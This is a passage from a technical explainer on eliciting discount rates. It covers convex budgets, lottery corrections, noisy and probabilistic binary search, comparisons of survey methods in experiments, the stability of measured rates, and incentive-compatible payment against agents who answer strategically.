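Andreoni and colleagues judged the two corrections by how well they predicted choices. Estimates for each student from the convex budgets correctly predicted 86 percent of the choices in the price lists, almost as many as the 89 percent predicted by estimates fitted to those lists. The estimates that relied on lottery choices correctly predicted only 16 percent of the budget choices, compared with 75 percent for estimates fitted to the budgets. The lottery-based estimates repeatedly predicted that students would split the money, but 88 percent of the allocations were at one end of the budget.

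This favors the convex budgets for predicting choices about dated payments, but does not settle the discount rate. The standard error of the 74 percent estimate was 39 percentage points, so the data are compatible with the 47 percent from the other method. The ratio formula also never predicts a payment of zero, but most of the students' choices included one. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and tried a statistical method designed to handle such choices, which gave the 63 percent estimate.

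An analyst can also learn δ and σ by asking either-or questions instead of asking the agent to divide a budget, if some of the plans pay on both dates. Sun's choice lists work this way. Suppose a fixed plan pays 20 now and 20 next year. One binary search finds the single payment now that is as good as this plan, and another finds the single payment next year that is as good. For the agent with δ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, these payments are 72.2 and 89.1. Their ratio, 0.81, is the uncorrected estimate δ^(1/σ). Comparing the payment now with the fixed plan gives a second equation, (72.2/20)^σ = 1 + δ, and only δ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 satisfy both.

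### Comparing streams of equal payments

In 2016, Arthur Attema and colleagues introduced a method that needs neither lotteries nor a formula for utility. The person compares two periods in which life is better by the same amount. In *Discounting health and money* (2018), Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues asked people to imagine having 20 percent more purchasing power, either from now until year t or from year t until year 20. The analyst varies t until the person is indifferent between the two.

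Let C be the share of the 20 years' total discount weight that falls before t, u(a) the utility of the higher purchasing power, and u(b) that of the present one. Indifference means that

C·u(a) + (1 − C)·u(b) = C·u(b) + (1 − C)·u(a)

This simplifies to (2C − 1)·[u(a) − u(b)] = 0. Since the person prefers the higher purchasing power, C must be one half. The first t years therefore carry as much weight as all the remaining years. For an agent who doesn't discount, t is 10 years. For an exponential agent with δ = 0.9, it is about 5.5 years, regardless of σ. The analyst can then divide each half in the same way and trace the discount function without assuming its functional form.

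Attema and colleagues interviewed 505 residents of the Paris region, aged 30 to 50, at home. They adjusted t in whole years, using a search similar to binary search, because people in the pilot sessions found months too difficult. This limits the precision of each answer. For the agent with δ = 0.9, the first search would show only that t lies between 5 and 6 years, which corresponds to an annual rate of about 9 to 13 percent. The median rate, estimated from five such points for each person, was 6.5 percent for money and 2.2 percent for health, which the interviewers described as relief from mild but continuous back pain.

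These rates are far below those in the student experiments, but curvature may not be the only reason. Attema and colleagues did not estimate the same people's rates assuming linear utility. The choices in their study were hypothetical and covered 20 years instead of a few weeks. The researchers also suggest that people can express a low discount rate more easily when comparing streams than when comparing sums such as $250 now and $262.50 in a year, where the difference can seem negligible.

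The method replaces assumptions about utility with separability, meaning that the value of a payment at one date does not depend on payments at other dates. Someone who enjoys seeing their income rise violates this assumption and may prefer the later improvement for that reason. About 30 percent of the participants had negative discount rates for money, which such a preference would produce. In the 2016 study's direct test, separability held for 80 percent of participants.

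### Is utility under risk the same as utility over time?

The σ estimated from lotteries differs from the σ estimated from convex budgets, so a correction based on risk can make the estimated discount rate less accurate. Suppose an agent has δ = 0.9 and a σ of 0.9 for choices over time, but behaves as if σ were 0.5 when choosing between lotteries. Without a correction, the analyst infers an annual rate of 12.4 percent, close to the true 11.1 percent. After correcting with the σ from the lotteries, the analyst infers 6 percent.

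Sun cites three kinds of evidence that the two utilities differ. Andreoni and Sprenger found no correlation between the curvature of people's utility in convex budgets and in risky choices. Three other studies, published between 2013 and 2020, found that the amount of curvature differs between the two settings. A 2022 study by Sun and Jan Potters found that curvature changes in opposite directions in the two settings as payoffs grow. Sun therefore recommends measuring both utility and discounting from choices over time alone.

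Distorted probabilities could explain part of the difference. If people treat a 50 percent chance as less than 50 percent, their lottery choices will suggest more curvature than their utility has. Researchers have corrected lottery choices for this distortion, but Sun describes it as an open question whether the correction makes the two utilities agree.

Laury and colleagues' results, however, give some support to the correction. Their probability list doesn't use σ, so it can check the corrected rate independently. To turn the uncorrected 55.5 percent into the 12.2 percent from the probability list, σ would have to be about 0.26, which is close to the 0.30 estimated from the students' lottery choices. If their utility over time had been nearly linear, the corrected rate should have differed widely from the probability list's rate. But this check depends on the probability list, and would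 mislead if many students ignored the dates.

Certainty may also matter more than risk in general. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, varied the risk of payments on different dates. Expected utility with discounting predicted choices well when all payments were risky, but failed sharply when some were certain. They attribute this failure to a direct preference for certainty. An analyst who varies probabilities should therefore keep both options uncertain, as Laury and colleagues did. Comparing a 90 percent chance now with a guaranteed payment next year would be less reliable than comparing a 45 percent chance now with a 50 percent chance next year, even though both ratios are 0.9.

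Another possible explanation is that people don't simply add up the utilities of different dates. If they did, an equal chance of 100 now or 100 next year would be as good as an equal chance of 100 on both dates or nothing on either. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues found that people are averse to the second kind of lottery, in which good outcomes come together, and rejected the additive model. Without that model, one curve need not describe both how people treat risk and how they spread money over time. But this finding doesn't favor the alternative methods, because convex budgets and the comparison of streams also rely on adding up utilities across dates.

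### Borrowing, saving and doubts about payment

Even with linear utility, a choice about money may reflect the interest rates available outside the experiment. Suppose an agent can save at 2 percent a year and borrow at 8 percent. If the analyst offers a choice between 99 now and 100 next year, the agent should take the 99, which would grow to more than 100 in a savings account. If the immediate amount is 90 instead, the agent should wait for the 100, because it could borrow 92.59 now and repay the loan with the 100. The search would return a δ between 0.926 and 0.980 even for a very impatient agent.

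Few people seem to reason this way in experiments. Their answers can imply discount rates of 50 or 100 percent, far above most borrowing rates. Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams explained the strategy to participants in a 1999 experiment, and Andreoni and Sprenger report that this made them only slightly more patient. People who can't borrow may take the sooner payment because they need the money, although a 2010 study found little relation between participants' answers and their credit reports. Analysts can reduce the problem by asking about things that are harder to trade between dates, such as effort or health.

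Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive has the same effect as impatience. If an agent with linear utility and δ = 0.9 thinks next year's payment has a 90 percent chance of arriving, it values 100 next year at 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 now. The agent with σ = 0.5 and no doubts has the same indifference point.

Doubt about payment cancels out if the agent has the same doubt about both payments. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore tried to make the sooner and later payments equally reliable and equally convenient. Both arrived as checks in the student's campus mailbox, even when the sooner one was due the same day. Students received $5 on each date whatever they chose, addressed their own envelopes, and got a professor's business card in case a check went missing. In a survey, 97 percent said they trusted they would be paid. The experiment found no present bias, the extra impatience about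 immediate payments that β measures in quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Unequal doubt may therefore account for some of the present bias in other experiments. But even the same-day checks were not immediate, so Andreoni and Sprenger could have missed a bias that lasts only a few hours.

Many experiments put both payments in the future. In their first experiment, Laury and colleagues delayed the sooner payment by three weeks. In their second, students chose the sooner payment more often when it was immediate than when it came after two weeks. This could mean that they had a special preference for immediate money, or that they doubted they would collect a later payment.

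Delaying both payments removes only the doubt that applies equally to both. If each additional year carries a 10 percent chance that the payment never arrives, an agent with δ = 0.9 behaves at every delay like one with δ = 0.81 who trusts the payment fully. The analyst would need separate evidence about the agent's trust to tell the two apart.

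## Unreliable answers

Curved utility and doubts about payment push an agent's answers in the same direction every time. Agents also make random mistakes, and plain binary search cannot recover from them. Suppose the agent with δ = 0.83 from the worked example misreads the fifth question and waits for the 100 instead of taking 84.375. The analyst discards every sum below 84.375, including the true indifference point of 83. The last two answers are correct, but the search ends with an estimate of 0.848, which is off by nearly twice the tolerance of 0.01.

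If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all seven are correct 48 percent of the time (0.9^7). In this example, a single mistake in either of the last two answers would still leave the estimate within 0.01 of the truth, so the chance of meeting the tolerance is 58 percent. More questions don't help, because after a mistake they only divide the wrong part of the range more finely.

After a mistake, every correct answer points back toward the discarded half, so the remaining answers are all the same. This can also happen without a mistake. If all indifference points are equally likely, the last five answers in an error-free search of seven questions are identical one time in 16. An analyst who sees such a run can check for a mistake by repeating the question just before it.

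### Asking each question several times

The simplest remedy is to repeat every question and take the majority answer. With a 10 percent error rate, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, so a seven-step search succeeds 82 percent of the time. It takes up to 21 questions, or about 15 on average if the analyst moves on as soon as two answers agree. Asking each question five times raises the success rate to 94 percent but takes up to 35 questions.

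Repeating a question works only if the mistakes are independent. A person may remember the earlier answer and repeat it, and a language model may be misled by the same wording each time. In the experiment in *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, participants answered all 80 questions about discounting in random order and then answered them all again in a new order, which made memory less useful.

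Repetition also uses as many questions on easy decisions as on hard ones, and it discards information by treating a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-nothing vote.

### Searching with probabilities

In probabilistic bisection, the analyst assigns a probability to every possible indifference point, asks about the median (the sum with half the probability on each side), and adjusts the probabilities after each answer without ruling out any part of the range. With a 10 percent error rate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer indicates by 1.8 (twice the chance of a correct answer) and those on the other side by 0.2 (twice the chance of an incorrect one).

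Suppose the indifference point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The analyst offers 50, and the agent waits. The probability that the indifference point is above 50 rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, and the probability that it is below 50 falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The new median is 72.2, because 0.1 of the probability lies below 50 and 0.4 lies between 50 and 72.2. The analyst offers 72.2 next, instead of the 75 that a plain binary search would use, to allow for the chance that the first answer was wrong.

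The next table shows what happens if the agent with δ = 0.83 takes the 50 by mistake and then answers correctly.

| Query | Offer | Answer | Probability that the indifference point is above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | Takes the offer (mistake) | 10% |
| 2 | 27.8 | Waits for the 100 | 18% |
| 3 | 40.1 | Waits for the 100 | 32% |
| 4 | 47.0 | Waits for the 100 | 58% |
| 5 | 57.1 | Waits for the 100 | 92% |

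Three correct answers outweigh the mistake, and by the fifth query the search has returned to the correct half.

According to *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023), Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam introduced the problem of searching with wrong answers, and Michael Horstein developed it in 1963 while studying communication over noisy channels. Horstein's scheme queries the median, as above. Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov adapted it in 1974 for a range divided into cells. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) describes their algorithm as querying one of the two ends of the cell that contains the median. This suits an analyst who can offer only whole-dollar amounts.

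### How many more queries the analyst needs

Horstein's interest in communication also explains how much the mistakes cost. The agent is in effect sending the analyst the position of the indifference point over a line that garbles some of the symbols. The worked example has 128 cells, so identifying one takes log₂ 128 = 7 bits of information. An answer that is always correct carries one bit. If it is wrong with probability p, it carries at most

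1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.1 this is 0.531, and 7/0.531 is about 13. An analyst who wants to be almost certain of finding the right cell therefore needs at least 13 queries on average, whatever the method.

| Error rate | Most information per answer, in bits | Minimum queries for 7 bits | Chance that seven answers are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 8 | 93% |
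| 10% | 0.53 | 13 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 25 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 59 | 8% |
| 40% | 0.03 | 241 | 3% |

A real search needs more than the minimum, because the analyst also has to confirm that the final cell is the right one. Burnashev and Zigangirov proved that, for n cells and an accepted failure probability q, the average number of queries need not exceed

[log₂ n + log₂(1/q) + log₂((1 − p)/p)] / (information per answer)

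For 128 cells, a 10 percent error rate and a 5 percent chance of failure, this gives 27 queries. Asking each question five times takes up to 35 queries and fails slightly more often.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves upper and lower limits on the number of queries that match for long searches. The main improvement is that extra confidence requires fewer additional queries. With a 10 percent error rate, halving the chance of failure adds about 0.8 queries to the new limit, compared with about 1.9 to the Burnashev–Zigangirov limit. The number of queries still grows with the logarithm of the number of cells, so constant noise lengthens a search without changing how its length depends on the error tolerance.

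### Why mistakes are most common near the indifference point

A constant error rate is a poor description of most agents. Someone who is indifferent at 83 will hardly ever take 50 by mistake but may well choose either way when offered 82.81. The usual model is the logit choice rule, which makes the probability of taking an offer b depend on its distance from the indifference point b*:

P(takes b) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(b − b*)))

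The sensitivity, s, measures how sharply the agent distinguishes the two payoffs. At b = b*, the agent chooses each option with probability 1/2. The probability of a mistake falls as b moves away from b* in either direction, and it falls faster when s is larger. The table applies this rule to the seven offers in the worked example, with s = 0.5 per unit of money.

| Query | Offer | Chance of a mistake | Estimate of δ if this is the only mistake |
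|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | less than 0.01% | 0.496 |
| 2 | 75 | 2% | 0.746 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 10% | 0.879 |
| 4 | 81.25 | 29% | 0.809 |
| 5 | 84.375 | 33% | 0.848 |
| 6 | 82.8125 | 48% | 0.824 |
| 7 | 83.59375 | 43% | 0.840 |

The most damaging mistakes are now the least likely, so plain binary search usually ends fairly close to the true δ. But its estimate is within 0.01 of δ only 34 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent under a constant error rate of 10 percent. The final bracket is also misleadingly narrow, because the agent's last few choices are nearly random.

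In 2007, Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg studied this problem assuming only that the agent is never less likely to accept a higher offer. They showed that the number of queries needed to find, among n possible offers, one that the agent accepts with a probability within γ of one half is proportional to log n / γ². Toxicologists face the same problem when they look for the dose that kills half of a population.

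Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, point out that both of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms take more queries than simple repetition for any range an analyst could search in practice. Probabilistic bisection can wander among neighboring offers without settling on one when many of them are almost equally hard to judge. Gretta and Price's algorithm runs probabilistic bisection for most of the available queries and records where it goes. A fixed share of those places must be good enough, so a short second search through a sample of them finds one. In their simulations with a billion cells, repetition took 2.3 times as many queries as their algorithm. They report an advantage from about a thousand cells upward, which is more than the worked example needs.

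Near the indifference point, γ is about s/4 times the distance from b*, so a tolerance half as large makes γ half as large and multiplies the number of queries by about four. Assuming the logit rule gives a more exact figure. An answer reveals most about b* when the offer is at b* itself, where the agent's probability of accepting changes fastest. Each such answer contributes s²/4 of what statisticians call Fisher information, so after n answers the standard error of b* is at best 2/(s√n). Setting this equal to the grid width η = ρε/C from the noiseless search gives

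n = 4/(s²η²) = 4C²/(s²ρ²ε²)

The analyst also needs a few queries to get near b*, but their number grows only with log(1/ε). The total therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

| Tolerance for δ | Queries without noise | Queries near b* with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.005 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,600 |

Even these numbers are too low, because when an estimate's standard error equals the tolerance, its error exceeds the tolerance about a third of the time. Reducing this to 5 percent takes about four times as many answers. Without assuming the logit rule, an analyst needs even more. Gretta and Price prove a limit of about 160 queries for the first row of the table, not counting smaller terms.

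The choice of questions matters much more with this kind of noise, because the number of queries grows with the square of the inverse-Lipschitz constant C, whereas the noiseless count depends only on its logarithm. For an agent with δ = 0.99, using a delay of 100 periods instead of one increases sensitivity 37-fold and so reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 1,400, provided the agent judges sums equally well at both delays.

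The number of queries now also depends on the size of the fixed payoff, ρ. Doubling ρ cuts the number to a quarter if the agent can still distinguish offers a dollar apart equally well. If the agent notices only percentage differences, increasing ρ doesn't reduce the number of queries.

### Matching, price lists and binary search with people

People make both kinds of error. They hesitate between similar offers, and some don't read the question. In the first study of *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013), 200 of the 516 people recruited failed a check of whether they had read the instructions.

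Their second study compared three ways of finding indifference points with 276 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All the choices were hypothetical and compared $300 now with another sum in six months, one year or ten years. The first group used matching, filling in the sum that would make the two options equally attractive. The second group completed a ten-row price list for each delay, a method Hardisty and colleagues call titration. The third group answered ten binary search questions for each delay. The search ran from $200 to $15,000, so the first later payment offered was always $7,600. Each group did the same for losses. If a participant's answers were inconsistent, the software made them answer again.

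| | Matching | Price list | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for the whole survey | 6.3 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Participants who dropped out | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Inconsistent first attempts (gains) | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| Median hyperbolic rate per year (gains) | 1.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Share of variance a hyperbolic curve explains (gains) | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Average correlation with behavior (gains) | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

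Binary search was the slowest method and produced the most inconsistent answers. In theory, ten halvings reduce a range of $14,800 to about $14, far narrower than the gaps between the rows of a ten-row price list. But one early mistake can make the sum for one year exceed the sum for ten years. The layout may also explain part of the difference. People with price lists saw all three delays on one page and could keep their answers consistent, while people in the binary search group saw one question at a time.

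The last row of the table averages correlations with 19 outcomes, including smoking, savings, credit card debt and a choice between gift certificates worth $100 today or $200 in a year. Both choice-based methods predicted these outcomes better than matching did, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation between people. Hardisty and colleagues found no compelling advantage of binary search over the simpler price list. They did not retest the same people, so their results don't show which method is most repeatable.

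Their first study shows a problem that neither repetition nor probabilistic bisection can solve. Its price lists included later payments of up to $85,000, and the median discount rate for gains was 1.59 per year. An earlier study from the same laboratory, with people from the same pool, compared $250 today with sums between $230 and $410 in a year and found a median rate of 0.28. The gap isn't explained by the shorter list's upper limit of 0.64, because if most people's true rates had been above that limit, the median would have been at the end of the list. People probably took the sums on offer as a guide to what a reasonable answer would be. Matching was vulnerable as well, since people who had already seen a series of choices filled in higher sums. In a binary search, the range determines the first offer and may influence the answers in the same way.

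### A discount rate in five questions

The shortest common procedure varies the delay instead of the money. *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population* describes a version that starts with a choice between 50,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in three weeks. If the participant chooses to wait, the next question uses a longer delay, such as two years, and if they take the money now, it uses a shorter one, such as a day. Five choices give an estimate of the delay at which the later reward loses half its value. For a hyperbolic agent, that delay is also the most informative one, and the discount rate is 1 divided by it.

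*A 5-trial adjusting delay discounting task* (2014) introduced the procedure and tested it on 111 college students, who completed it six times for six different commodities. Each measurement took less than a minute. The discount rates were similar to, and correlated with, those from a longer task that adjusted the amount of money. The short task also reproduced known patterns, such as lower rates for larger sums.

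Five either-or questions can distinguish 32 delays, ranging from one hour to 25 years. If the delays are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is about 1.5 times the one before. A later version adds a sixth question, for 64 delays. These range from 4 seconds to 90 years in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* and from about 26 seconds to 52 years in *Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress*.

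The sixth question adds range and precision but doesn't protect against mistakes. Suppose the later reward loses half its value for someone after two years, a discount rate of 0.5 per year. If that person takes the immediate money by mistake on the first question, every later question will involve a delay of less than three weeks. The analyst will then report a rate of at least 17 per year, more than 30 times too high. The procedure also measures only one point on the discount curve, so the analyst must assume the curve is hyperbolic.

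### Letting a model of the agent choose the questions

Bayesian adaptive designs, in which a computer selects the question with the highest expected information, can extend probabilistic bisection to the logit rule by estimating the agent's sensitivity along with the discount rate. The analyst can then learn from the answers how reliable the agent is, whereas probabilistic bisection alone requires knowing this in advance.

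In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) compared one such method, adaptive design optimization, with a staircase that raised or lowered the immediate sum after each answer. They tested 58 college students on two visits about a month apart, and 35 patients with substance use disorders on a single visit. On every visit, each person completed both procedures twice, with 42 questions each time. The table shows how well each procedure's two discount rates from the same visit agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

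| | Adaptive design | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, students' first visit | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Agreement, students' second visit | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Agreement, patients | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Questions needed to reach 0.9, students' first visit | 7 | Not reached in 42 |
| Questions needed to reach 0.9, students' second visit | 6 | 39 |
| Questions needed to reach 0.9, patients | 11 | 27 |

The adaptive estimates were also more precise. On the students' first visit, the typical uncertainty in the discount rate was about 13 percent with the adaptive design and about 50 percent with the staircase. A third experiment used only the adaptive design, with 808 Mechanical Turk workers. Agreement was again high, at 0.97 after 20 questions, but the uncertainty in each person's rate was about 40 percent. Ten to 20 questions take one to two minutes. The five-question task is even faster, but Ahn and colleagues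 note that nobody had rigorously tested its precision or repeatability.

An adaptive design still depends on the range of values it considers. Ahn and colleagues initially capped the discount rate at 0.1, and some patients' estimates reached the cap. They raised the cap to 1 after 15 patients. Even with well-chosen questions, a method can also repeat the same error, so close agreement between two sessions doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

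A better test is whether the estimates predict other answers. *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, by Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, tests a method called DEEP in this way. DEEP assumes quasi-hyperbolic discounting and the logit rule. After each answer, it finds the most probable parameters and picks the question expected to concentrate the probability most tightly around them. To avoid delays, Toubia and colleagues worked out every possible sequence of 20 questions in advance and stored them in a table of about a million rows. Once all the answers are in, a statistical model estimates everyone's parameters together, so that the group's typical values help correct for an individual's erratic answers.

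Toubia and colleagues assigned 150 Mechanical Turk workers to DEEP and 146 to a set of 15 short price lists with 75 choices in total. Before starting their task, all the workers named the sums that would make them indifferent between payments on eight pairs of dates. DEEP took 2.4 minutes on average and the price lists took 4.0. The two methods predicted the eight sums equally well, with a typical error of about $17. The researchers did not retest anyone to see whether the estimates were stable.

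DEEP and the price lists predicted choices equally well, but the average daily discount rate was 0.0071 with DEEP and 0.0037 with the price lists. At those rates, a payment a month away kept about 81 percent of its value in the DEEP group and 90 percent in the price-list group, leaving aside any special preference for immediate money. An analyst who only wants to predict choices could use either method, but one who wants the parameter itself would get quite different answers.

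The estimated sensitivity was about 1 per dollar. Under the logit rule, these participants would pick the option they valued less in about a quarter of choices when the two differed by one dollar, and in about 4 percent when they differed by three. Toubia and colleagues also describe a study of 244 homeowners in which discount rates measured with DEEP were higher among people who owed more than their homes were worth, while rates measured with price lists showed no difference.

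### Whether the parameter itself stays the same

In Ahn and colleagues' experiment, which used an adaptive design, agreement between measurements within a visit was 0.96 or more, but agreement between the students' two visits, a month apart, leveled off at around 0.8 within ten questions. Dividing 0.8 by 0.97, roughly the agreement within a visit, gives 0.82 as an estimate of how closely the underlying rates agreed. Most of the disagreement between visits therefore seems to come from real change over the month rather than from noisy answers, and no questioning procedure can remove it. Students whose choices were less consistent on the first visit also tended to show larger changes, though the relationship was weak.

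Other studies report similar or lower stability. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites earlier work by Kirby that found a correlation of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* found correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 between measurements. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* found a correlation of 0.51 for a standard questionnaire among 97 people. Stability matters in medicine because a change in someone's discount rate might mean that a treatment is working. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024) combined 262 measures from 39 samples in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability*, partly to provide a benchmark for distinguishing such changes from ordinary variation.

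The parameter can also depend on how people learn about the delay. Experiments with animals use delays of seconds, which the animal experiences, while experiments with people usually describe delays of weeks or months in words. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, gave both kinds of task to 63 students in Shanghai. In the task without words, the pitch of a tone indicated the size of the later reward and the speed of its pulsing indicated the delay. Students who chose the later reward had to wait for it. A second task described the same short delays in writing, and a third described delays of days. Each student made at least 160 choices in each task, for real money.

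The students' choices were less consistent in the task with tones, probably because they also had to interpret the sounds. But they ranked similarly in patience across tasks. The rank correlation was 0.76 between the two tasks with short delays, 0.54 between the two written tasks, and 0.36 between the task with tones and the one with delays of days. Within each task, the share of later rewards each student chose was fairly stable across sessions two weeks apart, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.82. Some of the similarity between tasks may have come from their shared screen layout. When Lukinova and colleagues changed the layout of the written tasks for another 25 students, the correlation between the two tasks with short delays was weaker.

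The discount rates themselves differed greatly. In the written tasks, a reward lost half its value for a typical student after about 33 seconds when the delays were in seconds, and after about 52 days when they were in days, which is more than 100,000 times as long. After adjusting for the larger payments in the task with longer delays, the rates still differed by a factor of about 10,000. A rate measured over seconds therefore helps somewhat in predicting which students will be more patient over days, but hardly helps in predicting which offers they will accept.

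The students might have looked at the numbers and ignored the units. Lukinova and colleagues tested this by offering 16 people delays in days and in weeks. If people had ignored the units, their daily discount rate would have been seven times as high in the task with days. Instead the two rates were similar and had a correlation of 0.92. Two other explanations remain. People may judge a delay against the other delays in the same task, so that ten days seems short beside a month and ten seconds seems long beside three. Or they may dislike waiting in front of a screen with nothing to do, whereas they can do other things while waiting for a payment next month.

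## Agents who answer strategically

Repeating a question helps against honest mistakes, but not against an agent who deliberately gives the same wrong answer every time. An agent may have a reason to do this when the choices are real, because each answer in a binary search determines the next offer. Economists usually pay participants for one of their choices, picked at random after the last question. Suppose the analyst does this in the seven-question search with the agent whose δ is 0.83, who values 100 units at date 2 as much as 83 units at date 1. The table compares answering truthfully with refusing the first four offers and taking the last three. All values are in units at date 1.

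| Query | Offer to a truthful agent | Value of its choice | Offer to a strategic agent | Value of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 83 (waits) | 50 | 83 (waits) |
| 2 | 75 | 83 (waits) | 75 | 83 (waits) |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.5 (takes) | 87.5 | 83 (waits) |
| 4 | 81.25 | 83 (waits) | 93.75 | 83 (waits) |
| 5 | 84.375 | 84.4 (takes) | 96.875 | 96.9 (takes) |
| 6 | 82.8125 | 83 (waits) | 95.3125 | 95.3 (takes) |
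| 7 | 83.59375 | 83.6 (takes) | 94.53125 | 94.5 (takes) |
| Average | | 83.9 | | 88.4 |

The agent lies only twice, refusing 87.5 and 93.75 although both are worth more than 83. It loses 4.5 or 10.75 units if the analyst pays out on one of those questions. In return, each of the last three offers is worth at least 11 units more than waiting. No other pattern of answers earns more on average. The final bracket runs from 93.75 to 94.53, so the analyst puts δ at 0.94 and the annual discount rate at about 6 percent, when the true rate is about 20 percent.

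A truthful agent with δ = 0.94 would give the same seven answers, so the analyst can't detect the lies by checking the answers for consistency. Running the search in both directions is a better test. If the analyst fixes the earlier payoff and varies the later one, the agent gains by holding out for larger later payoffs, which makes it look less patient than it is. An honest agent with linear utility gives the same δ both ways.

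Paying out only on the last question makes the problem worse. The agent would then refuse six offers, accept the seventh at 99.2, and appear to have a δ of about 0.99.

### Fixed questions and hidden connections

The agent gains nothing by lying if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance. In a price list, one row is drawn at random for payment, so an answer matters only if its row is drawn, and a false answer then gives the agent the option it likes less. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Healy, Azrieli and Chambers assume only that people never choose a gamble that another gamble dominates, and prove that paying for one randomly chosen problem is essentially the only incentive compatible rule, meaning that nobody gains by answering untruthfully. The proof doesn't cover a binary search, because each answer changes the later questions.

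Some experimenters keep the adaptive questions but make it hard to see how early answers affect later questions. In *I Choose For You* (2026), the indifference points from one set of questions determined the sums in two later sets, so participants could have gained by distorting their early answers. The researchers asked several versions of each question in random order and transformed the indifference points algebraically before reusing them. They also assumed that people treat each question as if it were the only one.

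Concealment prevents strategic answers only while the agent doesn't understand the procedure. In *Prince*, Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2021) accept that the algorithms behind adaptive designs such as DEEP are too complicated for participants to exploit. But they point out that participants therefore can't verify that answering truthfully is in their interest, and have to trust the experimenter.

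### Undoing a predictable overstatement

In *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, Echenique and Prasad assume that the agent knows the whole procedure and exploits it. Their main example is a price list that elicits a certainty equivalent. The analyst offers a choice between a lottery and a sure sum, raises the sum until the agent accepts it, and then stops. Stopping there takes fewer questions than going through the full list.

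Suppose the lottery pays 0 or 100 with equal chances, and the sure sums are 10, 20, and so on up to 100. An agent with linear utility values the lottery at 50. The analyst picks one of the questions asked at random and pays out the agent's choice. If the agent stops at 50, its payout is worth 50 whichever question is picked. If it holds out until 60, it has a one-in-six chance of getting 60 instead of the lottery, for an average gain of 1.67. If it holds out until 100, it has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 50, for an average gain of 5. The agent therefore refuses every sum below 100.

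An agent's overstatement does no harm if the analyst can calculate the true certainty equivalent from it. Echenique and Prasad point out that this is possible because an agent with a higher certainty equivalent also holds out for a higher sum. Economists call this a structural method because it relies on a model of how the agent chooses.

Under the usual random payment, however, many agents can give the same report. For utility x^σ and a long list of closely spaced sums from 0 to 100, the best stopping point is

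100 · [1/(2(1 − σ))]^(1/σ)

as long as this is below 100. An agent with σ = 0.3 has a certainty equivalent of 9.9 and holds out until about 33. From σ = 0.5 upward, every agent holds out until 100. Certainty equivalents between 25 and 50 all produce the same report, and the analyst can't tell them apart.

The analyst can avoid this by choosing the payment probabilities. Consider the search for δ again, with linear utility. After the last question, the agent's answers amount to a report y, the lowest sum at date 1 that it claims to accept. The analyst pays y at date 1 with probability 1 − y/100, and otherwise pays 100 at date 2. If the true indifference point is b*, the agent's expected gain over b* is

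(1 − y/100)(y − b*)

which is largest at y = (100 + b*)/2. The agent with b* = 83 reports 91.5. The analyst doubles this, subtracts 100, and recovers 83. Because the payment depends only on the final report, the agent gains nothing from steering the intermediate questions, and the analyst can find y by binary search. Doubling y also doubles any error in it, which costs one extra question.

This correction goes wrong if the agent is honest. An honest agent would report 83, and the analyst would conclude that its indifference point was 66. The analyst has to know both that the agent is strategic and that it calculates correctly.

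### Keeping the overstatement to one step

Echenique and Prasad divide the range of sure sums into n equal steps of length ℓ. An agent who reports the sum x_t receives it with probability p_t, and otherwise plays the lottery. They choose probabilities that fall so steeply from one sum to the next that the agent never wants to overstate by much.

The proof uses two numbers. M is the largest difference in utility between the top and bottom of the range for any agent in the family. K is an inverse-Lipschitz constant for utility, such that any two sums differ in utility by more than K times the difference between them. Earlier, an inverse-Lipschitz condition limited the error in converting a ratio into a parameter. Here, it ensures that an overstatement of one step is worth something to every agent, so that the agent prefers it to a larger overstatement with a much smaller chance of payment.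 The requirement is

p_(t+1) < (Kℓ/2M) · p_t

An agent whose certainty equivalent lies exactly on the grid then reports the next higher sum. For other agents, Echenique and Prasad conclude that if the agent reports x_(t+1), the certainty equivalent lies between x_(t−1) and x_(t+1). If the steps are no longer than ε/2, the analyst knows the certainty equivalent to within ε.

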